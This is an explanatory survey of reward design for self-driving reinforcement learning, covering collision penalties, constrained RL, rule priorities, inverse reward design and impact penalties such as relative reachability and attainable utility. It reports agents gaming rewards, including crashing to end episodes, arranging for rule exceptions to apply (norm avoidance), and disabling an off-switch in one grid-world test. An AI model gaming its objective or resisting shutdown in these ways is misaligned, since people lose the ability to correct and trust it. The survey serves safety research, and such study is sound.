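Under the roundabout reward, the car loses 10 points for a collision and one point for every second that passes, and an episode can last 50 seconds. A car that drives well earns about 49 points a second, so crashing would lower its score. But a car that is stuck, or that hasn't learned to drive yet, loses 50 points by standing still until time runs out and only 10 or 11 by crashing straight away. Crashing gives a better score whenever continuing would lose the car more points than the collision penalty.

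The junction reward has the same collision penalty of 10, but the car loses only 0.05 points a second, and the longest episodes last 60 seconds. Waiting loses it at most 3 points, so it gains nothing by crashing early. A designer therefore can't tell whether a collision penalty is large enough without knowing the time penalty and the time limit.

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, state that multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Adding the same number to every reward can change it, unless all possible trips from a given state have the same number of steps. A designer who subtracts a point per step to hurry the car along also makes a crash relatively more attractive.

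### Why designers keep the penalty low

Low penalties have a practical purpose. A learner crashes often at first. If each crash carries a large penalty, it may correctly learn that it isn't safe enough to drive, and stop moving. It then gathers no more driving experience and never improves.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) subtracts 1 point for a collision and awards 100 for completing the route. The paper says the collision penalty must be "sufficiently small that the agent is not penalized for starting to drive".

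*DriveMind* (2025) reports that two agents whose only reward was −1 for a collision ended up barely moving, which designers fear large penalties will cause. This is weak evidence against large penalties, because with no reward for driving, staying parked is optimal whatever the size of the penalty. A third agent in the same comparison, which was rewarded for driving and heavily penalised for unsafe behaviour, is more relevant. It did drive, though often too cautiously.

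Collision penalties aren't the only cause of the problem. Jaeger and colleagues also trained agents on a popular reward with separate terms for speed, position and orientation. With larger batches of training data, the car stayed still on many routes, where it scored well for position and orientation.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can avoid the trap without permanently lowering the collision penalty. They can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves. In the taxi example, a taxi that completes half of its trips scores higher by driving than by parking only if the crash penalty is below 16 points. That limit rises to 144 points at 90 percent and 1,584 at 99 percent. The full penalty would remain part of the task's definition, and the smaller ones would be temporary aids to learning. This seems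 sensible, but Knox and colleagues leave a practical demonstration to future research.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward function, trained an agent, watched how it drove, adjusted the weights and repeated this until they were satisfied. In a later survey of 24 expert practitioners, reported in Knox's slides, 92 percent had designed their most recent reward this way.

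This method produces a collision penalty that made one algorithm drive acceptably in one simulator after a certain amount of training. The penalty may have little to do with how bad a collision is, and it may lead to different behaviour if someone later trains the agent for longer or uses another algorithm. Knox's slides also report experiments in which reward functions that worked best in one learning set-up could be suboptimal in another.

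Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune extra rewards that only help the agent learn, if these are kept separate from the true reward. A designer may also change the true reward after watching an agent and realising that the reward measures the wrong thing.

Tuning does catch some mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suggest that trial and error had already removed them. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) describe such a case in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*. Their first reward penalised a car that failed to brake within a set distance of a red light or an occupied crossing. With a long distance, the car stopped too early. With a shorter one, it could avoid the penalty and learned to break the rules. They fixed this by placing an invisible, stationary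 vehicle at the stop line, so the car could stop as it would behind any other vehicle.

Tuning can also make a reward encourage riskier driving. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early reward that taught the car to avoid collisions but made it too conservative, so the designers replaced the reward.

Trial and error is least useful for harms that nobody looks for. Knox and colleagues describe a reward for progress that leaves out the passenger's experience. The car may learn to accelerate and brake sharply, and a designer who checks only its route and its collisions will miss this. A reward can also include a harm without distinguishing between victims, and none of the ten rewards in the audit penalizes hitting a pedestrian more than hitting a car.

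### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Six more recent rewards, all for simulators, are specified in enough detail to apply the same tests and check whether designers have raised the penalty for a collision since the audit.

Jaeger and colleagues' reward scores a car that crashes halfway above a parked car, with 50 − 1 = 49 points against 0. To discourage crashes, they rely mainly on ending the episode, so the car can't earn the rest of its reward. A perfect driver would avoid every collision, because completing the route always scores highest. But this makes the number of points lost in a crash depend on how much of the route is left. The car loses 101 points at the start and only 11 with a tenth of the route to go, even if the pedestrian's injuries are the same.

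*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) does penalise hitting a pedestrian or cyclist more than hitting a vehicle, by 15 points to 10. The car gains 25 points for arriving, up to 0.7 per step for keeping to the desired speed, and 0.1 per metre of progress. With steps of a tenth of a second and a desired speed of 10 metres per second, it can earn up to 8 points a second, so about two seconds of driving offsets the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

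Li and Okhrin's full system combines this reward with a hard constraint, a separate limit on the risk the car may impose on everyone on the road. An agent trained on the reward alone crashed in two of the four traffic situations they describe in detail, while the full system crashed in none.

The other four rewards are:

- *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. The car can carry on after a crash, so one that hits somebody and then arrives still gets 0.25, more than a parked car.
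- *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) gives 200 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 500 for a collision, which ends the episode.
- *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 point for the goal. The collision penalty is a random number between 0 and 3, plus a tenth of the car's speed.
- Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give 0.25 points for each waypoint along the route. Their collision penalty also rises with speed and has a random multiplier. At 10 metres per second it is at most 2 points, or eight waypoints.

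The table below assumes a speed of 10 metres per second. For Li and Okhrin, it uses a one-minute trip; for Sisask et al., a route of 40 waypoints and the highest penalty; and for *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the average penalty. The last three rows include only the terms for collisions and arrival, and assume that a car that crashes doesn't arrive.

| Reward | Parked | Crashes halfway | Arrives | Share of trips that can end in a crash before parking scores better |
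|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 0 | 49 | 100 | all |
| Li and Okhrin, without the risk limit | 0 | 225 | 505 | all |
| Sisask et al. | 0 | 3 | 10 | all |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 0 | −0.75 | 1 | 57% |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* | 0 | −2.5 | 1 | 29% |
| *Dreaming Across Towns* | 0 | −500 | 200 | 29% |

Three of the six rank the parked car above the crash, compared with two of nine in the audit. That may be a sign of progress, but the six rewards were chosen because they were described in enough detail, so they are not a representative sample. The accepted crash rates are still very high. A reward that allows crashes on 29 percent of trips allows one every three trip lengths. By the audit's figures, the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash, so the trips would have to be nearly 700 km long to match that rate.

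Some of this leniency is deliberate. Sisask et al. draw the penalties at random, and give each agent its own penalty values as input, to fill the simulator with varied drivers. Reckless drivers are useful there because other agents can learn to cope with them. This doesn't explain the low penalty in *CaRL*, which is meant to produce a good driver.

Rewards for particular driving habits are still common. Knox and colleagues found them in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists speed control and staying near the centre of the lane among the most frequent reward terms, along with collision penalties.

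In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) consider emergencies in which braking can't prevent a collision and the car must stay on course or swerve. An optional reward term subtracts 100 points if the car swerves into people. They chose this penalty to be larger than any reward the agent could earn. The term subtracts nothing if the car stays on course and hits people in front of it, so any deterrent against that has to come from other parts of the reward.

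Designers can also ask a language model to write the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this on a motorway simulator. They extended the comparison from two trips to 500 and measured how closely the written reward's ranking matched the intended one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the goal was to maximise speed, rewards written from a description of the goal scored between 0.94 and 1.00. When the goal was to balance speed against safe distances between vehicles, they scored only 0.27 from a realistic description and 0.17 from a highly detailed one. The researchers also had a language model compare pairs of imagined trips and learned the weights from its choices. For the same goal, that method scored about 0 with the realistic description and 0.20 with the detailed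 one.

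## Putting the missing harm into the objective

Most published driving rewards already penalise collisions, but too lightly. Designers could correct the taxi's behaviour by raising the penalty, but the right size depends on the fare, the discount factor and the map as well as on the harm. If any of these changes, they have to work out the penalty again or set it so high that learning suffers.

Designers can also avoid this calculation by limiting the number of collisions, putting safety rules strictly ahead of reward, having the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what they want, learning the harm from people's feedback, or changing the street.

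### A limit on collisions

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and harm separate. Let J_R(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and J_C(π) its expected number of collisions per trip. The designers choose a limit d, and the problem becomes

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The limit is in collisions per trip, which designers can compare with accident statistics. They have no such yardstick for a penalty in points.

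Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, names two common ways to solve such problems. Constrained Policy Optimization enforces the limit during training. Lagrangian relaxation moves the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between two steps. The agent looks for the policy with the highest L for the current λ, and then the algorithm updates the multiplier with a step size η:

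new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d))

While λ is fixed, λ × d is a constant and does not affect which policy is best, so the agent maximises its return minus a penalty of λ points per collision. The algorithm learns the size of this penalty by raising λ when collisions exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below the limit.

Suppose the taxi is allowed to hit the pedestrian on one trip in a hundred (d = 0.01), and η is 0.5. At first λ is 0 and the taxi drives straight, so λ rises by 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 per round. After five rounds λ is 2.475, above the break-even penalty of 2, and the taxi switches to the detour. λ then falls by 0.005 per round until it drops below 2. The taxi drives straight once, which raises λ above 2 again, and the cycle repeats, with an average of 99 detours for every trip that hits the pedestrian.

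The taxi uses its whole allowance, because each collision still saves it 2 points. With a limit of zero, λ would rise until the taxi took the detour and then stay constant. If training stopped in the one round in a hundred when the taxi drives straight, the released taxi would hit the pedestrian on every trip.

With a limit on collisions, λ adjusts when other parts of the reward change. If the fare rose to 2,000 with a discount factor of 0.9, λ would automatically rise to the new break-even penalty of about 278, as long as collisions were discounted the same way as rewards. In the one-lane street, where the taxi cannot get around the pedestrian, a limit of zero makes it wait until time runs out.

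Singha points out that an agent can meet every constraint and still exploit a bad reward. For example, a taxi that gets a bonus for each pickup could collect the bonus repeatedly without a collision.

### Rules before reward

Designers can also rank safety strictly above reward. The agent first narrows its options to the actions with the fewest expected rule violations, then chooses among those by reward, so no fare is large enough to justify a collision.

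In Benoît Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, each taxi learns two tables. One estimates the return, as in ordinary Q-learning, and the other estimates future violations, each counted as −1. On the 5-by-5 grid, with a rule against entering an occupied square, the second table would exclude the move into the pedestrian whatever the fare or discount factor.

Real rules have exceptions, and the thesis handles these with a simulated debate between the taxi company and the police. Each side contributes arguments, some of which defeat others. For example, the argument that the vehicle is a taxi defeats the rule against stopping on the road, but the argument that there is parking nearby defeats the taxi argument and restores the rule. The agent commits a violation only when it breaks a rule that survives the debate.

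Alcaraz tested this on a 10-by-10 grid of road, pavement and walls. The taxi has 60 steps to collect a passenger and reach a building, which earns 100 points. A slow move subtracts 1 point, a fast move 0.5 and a collision with a wall 10. The taxi can pick up its passenger on the road or at a parking spot, where it loses 5 points for the customer's extra time. There are three rules:

- The taxi must not drive on the pavement.
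- It must not speed, unless it is evening and a passenger is aboard, in which case the customer counts as late. (The police can cancel this exception in cities.)
- It must not stop on the road, unless it is in service and has no parking nearby.

The first version of the grid is Taxi-A, and the other three each change something:

| Environment | Change from Taxi-A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | none | return of 77, out of a possible 79 without violations |
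| Taxi-B | time is free until the pickup, which earns 50 points, or 45 at the parking spot | return of 140.5, the maximum, with no violations |
| Taxi-C | the speed limit sometimes applies despite the exception (a 10 percent chance) | the taxi learned to obey it |
| Taxi-D | a new map with a shortcut across one pavement tile | the strict taxi stayed off the tile; a more tolerant one used it |

Each taxi trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes. In Taxi-A, the agent lost 2 points because it perceives time only in blocks of five steps. Taxis are out of service in the morning, and the agent couldn't tell when the morning was about to end, so it took a step back instead of collecting its passenger. In Taxi-B, the average return fell for a while as violations declined. The taxi had found the bonus for the pickup on the road, then learned that it must not stop there, and only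 later found the parking spot.

The simple version of strict priority counts all violations equally. If the taxi could avoid a pedestrian only by crossing two pavement tiles, it would count two violations against one and hit the pedestrian. Alcaraz suggests ranking or weighting the rules, but weights bring back the problem of choosing numbers.

Small errors in the violation table also matter, because any difference there outweighs any amount of reward. An action with an estimate of 0.998 loses to one with 0.999, even if their true values are equal. The tolerant version therefore keeps every action within a set margin of the best. In one example from the thesis, a safe action earns 10 points and another earns 15 but has 0.2 expected violations. The strict agent takes the first, and an agent with a margin of 0.3 takes the second.

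The margin applies to each move separately rather than to the whole trip, so a taxi with a margin of 1 could drive through one pedestrian and then another. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a similar margin for lost reward, but multiply it by 1 − γ at each step so that the total discounted loss stays within the amount the user accepted.

### Making a rule stop applying

In Taxi-B, the taxi waited for the evening so that it could speed legally. Its return of 140.5 is 45 for the pickup plus 100 for the delivery, minus 4.5 for nine fast moves. Nine slow moves would have given 136, so waiting raised the return by 4.5.

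Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent arranges for an exception to apply and then does what the rule would otherwise forbid. In another example, based on Pac-Man, the agent must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when it is next to an orange one. Eating ghosts earns reward, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

The exception in Taxi-B also relies on a proxy. In the thesis's worked example, the company's argument for speeding is that the customer can't arrive on time, but the grid uses "evening, with a passenger aboard" as a stand-in for lateness. Measuring lateness directly would help, but a taxi could still qualify for the exception by dawdling until its customer was late.

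To detect norm avoidance, Alcaraz adds a table that estimates how likely each rule is to lapse. An agent is responsible for a lapse if it chose an action that made the lapse more likely than another available action would have. He then compares three orders of priority:

- "Lex" first minimises violations, then minimises breaches of rules that the agent itself caused to lapse, and finally maximises reward.
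- "Lex-C" adds two priorities before reward. The agent should reach its goals, and it should keep to the rules where it can, even when an exception applies.
- "Lex-O" also forgives a lapse that came about while the agent was pursuing another goal within the rules.

He tested them on six small decision problems:

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward alone | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
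| Road blocked, no other route | use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Road blocked, longer legal route | take the longer route | no | no | yes | yes |
| Energy user may buy extra only after using too little from a shared pool | don't underuse the pool in order to buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but it leaves energy for its neighbours | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| Tram may speed only when late | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
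| The same, at a busy stop | wait for passengers, then keep to the speed limit | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lex-O's perfect score is weak evidence because Alcaraz devised both the method and the cases. His answer in the fourth row is a matter of judgement, and he suggests Lex-C for anyone who disagrees with it. Lex-O also needs more information from the designers, who have to mark which outcomes count as goals.

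### The written reward as evidence

A limit or a rule is useful only if somebody has thought of the harm. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, try to protect against harms that nobody considered. They assume that designers write a reward that works well in the setting they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how well the resulting behaviour scores on the true reward in the design setting, and β reflects how skilled the designers are. The agent uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible true reward given the written reward.

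*Inverse Reward Design* uses a test world called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The map used to design the reward has no lava, but the test map does. A penalty for lava would have made no difference on the design map, so leaving it out of the written reward is no evidence that lava is safe. The robot remains uncertain about lava, plans cautiously and goes around it.

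The same reasoning can protect the pedestrian. Suppose the designers developed the taxi on an empty grid, and the taxi treats 0, 3 and 100 as equally likely values for the true collision penalty. The best behaviour on an empty grid is the same for all three, so they remain equally likely. When a pedestrian appears, the straight route is worth 16, 13 or −84, an average of about −18. The detour is worth 14 in every case, so the taxi takes it, although the designers never mentioned pedestrians.

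Averaging works here because the taxi assigned probability only to penalties for hitting someone. If it assigned equal probability to a bonus of 100 and a penalty of 100, the straight route would average 16 again and beat the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to the bad possibilities.

The method can backfire if the harm was present in the design setting. Suppose a pedestrian stood on the straight route in that setting, and the designers could have written either no penalty or a penalty of 3, and wrote none by oversight. The method treats the omission as deliberate, so with β = 0.1, the probability that the true penalty is 100 falls from one in three to about one in 18,500. Averaged over the updated probabilities, the straight route is worth 14.6 and the detour 14, so the taxi drives through the pedestrian.

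Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their agent does substantially better than one that takes the written reward literally. In the harder versions of the test, the designer has no lava detector, and the agent has to recognize unfamiliar terrain from raw sensor features. A taxi that avoided everything unfamiliar might not drive past a carnival float or over wet leaves. Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey of side effects that the approach doesn't scale to large, complex settings. An exact calculation would require the agent to plan for every reward the designers might have written.

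Singha uses uncertainty in a simpler way, by giving less weight to a reward when several value estimates or human annotators disagree. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in tests with simulated annotators. It would probably not protect the pedestrian, because entering the occupied square reliably gives −1. After enough visits the estimates agree, so the method would not reduce the reward's weight.

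### Learning the harm from people

Wu and Lin's shaping method learns from recordings of ordinary behaviour, while Saisubramanian and colleagues collect feedback about the agent's own actions. Their agent starts with no knowledge of side effects. It gathers feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty in situations the feedback didn't cover, and plans again.

Researchers compared several kinds of feedback. The 5-by-5 grid has 100 combinations of square and move, and four of them lead into the pedestrian's square.

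| Feedback | What the person does | What it would do for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | gives a number for moves picked at random | 25 questions find one of the four harmful moves on average |
| Approval | accepts or rejects moves picked at random | the same, but a rejection doesn't show how bad the harm is |
| Corrections | watches the taxi and stops it before a harmful move | finds the collision on the first trip, but someone has to keep watching |
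| Demonstrations | drives a few trips | may miss the collision altogether |

Demonstrations can fail because the agent compares its own choices with the driver's only in places the driver visited. A driver who leaves the row at once never reaches the square just before the pedestrian. The taxi would learn that its first move, which was harmless, was wrong, but it would learn nothing about the second, which hits the pedestrian.

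The driving test used five 15-by-15 maps with puddles. Splashing carried a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was near and 5 otherwise. Corrections needed the least feedback. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced the harm after 500 questions. Demonstrations didn't always reduce it, even when there were more of them. When the researchers removed puddles and pedestrians from the features used for learning, the agent did worse because it couldn't connect the feedback with its cause.

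Saisubramanian and colleagues, unlike Alcaraz, put the task first and harm second. Their agent reduces harm as far as it can without giving up more than a set amount of reward. If that limit were only 1 point, the taxi would still drive through the pedestrian. They designed the method for harms that are undesirable but not critical to safety, and they acknowledge that the order may have to change for more serious harms.

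People can also compare whole trips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the designers' reward and learns a correction to add to it. People see a trip by the trained agent next to one by a reference policy, such as an older controller, and choose the better one. A standard model turns the difference in return into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(return of B − return of A))

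The taxi's original reward gives the straight route 16 and the detour 14, so the model predicts that people will prefer the straight route 88 percent of the time. If they prefer the detour 99 percent of the time, the correction has to lower the straight route's reward by about 6.6 points. That is enough to make the taxi take the detour, but far below the 100 points the designers intended. People's choices show which trip is better much more clearly than they show how much better it is. A taxi that sometimes slips sideways needed a penalty above 200 before it kept a safe distance, so it would need further comparisons between near and distant detours.

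The method also discourages changes to the reward for trips that the original reward already ranked correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, the method favors lowering the worse trip's reward over raising the better one's, on the assumption that most faulty rewards are too generous.

The researchers tested the method on traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic policy and a tomato-watering grid, with three training runs for each. The pandemic reward is most like the taxi's, because it leaves out the political harm of lockdowns. After two corrections, the repaired reward led to much better results than every alternative in three environments and tied with one alternative in traffic. In the insulin test, training for longer on the final repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

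All the preferences in these tests came from the true reward. People would have to judge whole episodes, which last 300 steps in the traffic simulator and 5,760 in the insulin simulator, and they might miss a brief collision in a long recording.

### Changing the street

When an agent can't avoid a harm, better feedback doesn't help much. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore also tried changing the environment. A person watches sample trips, estimates the harm and picks the change with the greatest benefit:

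benefit = reduction in harm − cost of the change

In one test, a car on a 25-by-15 map drove fast over potholes. The penalty was 2 for each shallow pothole and 5 for each deep one. Filling a pothole cost 2, and lowering the speed limit cost 0.5 for each pothole in the zone. Ten sample trips were enough to eliminate the harm when the algorithm could try every available change and the car's travel cost could rise by up to 25 percent. Some harm remained if the algorithm could try only four changes.

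Suppose the taxi's pedestrian is waiting at a bus stop in the middle of the row. If moving the stop counts as a loss of 10 points and the harm as a loss of 100, moving it gives a net benefit of 90 on the first trip alone. The taxi still drives straight and earns 16, and nobody gets hurt. In the one-lane street, a footbridge would let the taxi deliver its passenger safely, while a penalty, a limit or a rule can only make it wait.

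This works best when the danger stays in one place, but pedestrians cross where they like. Designers also have to predict the taxi's routes from a few trips. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that permanent changes may also cause new side effects or get in the way of other agents.

### Can designers list every harm?

The common objection to naming harms is that nobody can name them all. Saisubramanian and colleagues write in their survey that it is not feasible to anticipate every side effect at design time. They describe a self-driving car whose designers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and follows traffic rules. After release, it splashes people by driving fast through puddles.

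A few general rules may cover most cases. A rule against entering an occupied square would protect the pedestrian, the cats and babies in Wu and Lin's experiments, and many things that nobody thought to list. It wouldn't prevent the splash, because the car never touches anyone. A broader rule against harming people near the road would cover the splash too, but someone would have to build a detector that recognises harm and train it on a long list of examples.

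General rules can also forbid too much. The survey reports that self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that would not move. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds. Such exceptions accumulate. Alcaraz's three rules needed ten supporting definitions on a 10-by-10 grid, and the taxi still exploited one of the exceptions.

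The reply is strongest for severe harms that are easy to define, such as hitting a person. Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many side effects are significant but not bad enough to withdraw a product. Designers can reasonably learn about those from feedback after release, but they need the rule about pedestrians beforehand because the first feedback might be a collision.

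## Penalising side effects without listing them

A collision penalty protects pedestrians only if somebody remembered to write one. An impact penalty is an attempt to do without the list. The agent loses points for changing the world, whatever the change is, and the designers try to set the charge so that it outweighs a small saving but not the whole task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the general form. After each action, the agent receives

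task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The current state is compared with a baseline, which could be the agent's starting state or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β is the weight on d. Designers choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and a bad choice of either can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

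### Counting lost options

One obvious measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y), the reachability of state y from state x, be the agent's best chance of ever getting from x to y. The measure is 1 − R(current; baseline), which is 0 if the agent can be certain of returning to the baseline and 1 if it has no chance of doing so.

This is too crude, because breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both score 1. It also fails in the box world of Leike and colleagues. An agent that pushes the box sideways can push it back, but the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so it never returns to the exact starting state. Both routes therefore incur the full penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one, which leaves the box stuck in a corner.

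Relative reachability compares the agent's access to every state, not only to the baseline:

d = (1 / number of states) × sum over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

If each R is 0 or 1, d is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now. Once the box is in a corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so pushing it into the corner has a higher penalty than pushing it sideways. Agents that were penalised with this measure took the careful route.

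On the taxi's 5-by-5 grid, a state consists of the taxi's square (25 possibilities) and whether the pedestrian is standing or struck, which makes 50 states. The taxi can reach all of them before a collision. Afterwards it can't reach the 25 in which the pedestrian is standing, so d = 25/50 = 0.5. (Strictly, the taxi can't be on the pedestrian's square while the pedestrian is unhurt, so the exact deviation is 24/50 = 0.48, and the weight below is 4.17 instead of 4.) Driving around changes nothing permanently, so its deviation is 0.

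If the taxi is penalised once for the collision, the straight route returns 16 − 0.5β and the detour returns 14, so the taxi takes the detour if β is above 4. The designer doesn't have to mention pedestrians but still has to choose β, and as with a collision penalty, the right value depends on how much reward the collision saves.

The pedestrian also counts for no more than any other object the taxi could permanently alter. A balloon on the same square, either intact or burst, would give the same 50 states and the same 0.5.

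With several pedestrians, each further collision has a smaller penalty. Two pedestrians give 25 × 2 × 2 = 100 states. Hitting one rules out 50 of them, a deviation of 0.5. Hitting the other rules out 25 of the remaining 50, which adds 0.25. Suppose β is 5 and the taxi has already hit someone in a one-lane street. Hitting another person loses the taxi 1.25 points but saves it 2, so it hits someone it would otherwise have avoided.

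### A pedestrian who recovers

Now suppose the pedestrian is badly hurt but gets up again after a while. The taxi could wait and then reach every state it could reach before. Relative reachability counts only lost options, so the deviation is 0 and the taxi drives straight through even if β is a million.

Discounting helps a little, because it makes a state less reachable the more steps the agent needs to get there. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a recovery of 100 steps, the deviation is roughly 0.3. But this deviation reflects the delay, so it would be just as large if the taxi had only made the pedestrian wait indoors for 100 steps.

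### Keeping other goals within reach

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a more general measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP). It argues that designers can correct a reward after they see what the agent does, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed something that the corrected reward would value. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the right one.

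The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns a Q-table for each. For an action a in state s,

penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

scale(s) = sum over auxiliary goals i of Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Suppose the taxi has two auxiliary goals. From the taxi's current position, giving the pedestrian a lift is worth 10 and parking in the top right corner is worth 8. Driving into the pedestrian reduces the value of the lift to 0 and doesn't change the value of parking. The penalty is 10 and the scale is 18, so the taxi loses λ × 10/18. It therefore takes the detour if λ is above 3.6.

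The example assumes that the designers thought of giving the pedestrian a lift. Turner and colleagues instead generated the auxiliary goals at random, by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. On the taxi grid, a collision rules out about half of the states, so each random goal has a roughly even chance of losing its most valuable state. With five such goals, the chance that none loses its most valuable state is about 1 in 32. In their experiments, five random goals were enough.

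Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the link from random goals to the correct one as a "hope". That hope fails for the pedestrian who recovers, again because the taxi can then pursue nearly every goal as well as ever.

### Interference and offsetting

The starting state is a natural baseline if nothing moves except the agent. But suppose the pedestrian is waiting for a bus that will take them off the map for good. Their departure rules out half of the states, just as a collision would, and from then on the taxi loses 0.5β at every step. The taxi can avoid this loss by blocking the bus, a behaviour researchers call interference.

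*Penalizing side effects* tests for interference in a small sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast with or without taking the dish off the belt. On a scale where 0 means interference and 1 the best behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty, measured from the starting state, scored 0 because they took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

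Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates another problem, called offsetting. If the taxi had never acted, its passenger would still be at the pickup point, so a measure that counts every change will keep penalising the taxi for the delivery if the episode continues after the drop-off. The taxi could then score highest by collecting the fare and driving the passenger back.

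In the paper's test for this, a vase on a belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns 50 points. With discounted relative reachability and the never-acted baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise baseline avoids both problems in these tests. It compares the world after each action with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing for that step. The agent is penalised for each change once, when it causes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. Some effects take time to appear, so the agent also has to predict what would follow from acting and from not acting on that step if it did nothing afterwards.

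Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five grid worlds. In the one closest to the taxi example, a person walks back and forth across the agent's path, and the agent removes them on contact. The agent gets 1 point for the task, and the hidden score subtracts 2 for the side effect.

| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids the person | Leaves off-switch alone | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
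|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, stepwise, penalises only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Every penalty in the table protects the person. In the last two worlds, the agent behaves well without a penalty and misbehaves only with a badly designed one.

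AUP penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, and a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage that. A version of AUP that learned without a model of the world also failed the off-switch test, because it looked only one step ahead and missed most of the effect.

These results come from favourable conditions. The planning agents had perfect models of their worlds. *Penalizing side effects* tried eight values of β in each world and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer wouldn't normally have that score.

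The weight λ also has an upper limit. In the four worlds that have a goal square, reaching it ends the episode, and the agent can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty therefore equals the whole scale, and the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Unlike the taxi on the grid, a real taxi keeps rolling when the agent does nothing. *Penalizing side effects* gives the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

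The same problem arises when a pedestrian steps out in front of a moving taxi. If the taxi does nothing, it hits them, so the baseline already includes the collision and neither measure penalises driving on. AUP does penalise braking, because saving the pedestrian changes what the taxi can achieve, and AUP penalises increases as well as decreases.

The paper suggests "following the road" as a better default, but notes that a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Another possible default is handing control to a human driver. Marklund and colleagues mention Kosoy's 2021 proposal, which uses an agent that always delegates to a human, but to measure performance rather than as part of a penalty.

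### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Relative reachability needs an estimate for every pair of states. The taxi example has 50 states and therefore 2,500 pairs, but SafeLife levels have billions of states. In 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that both methods needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

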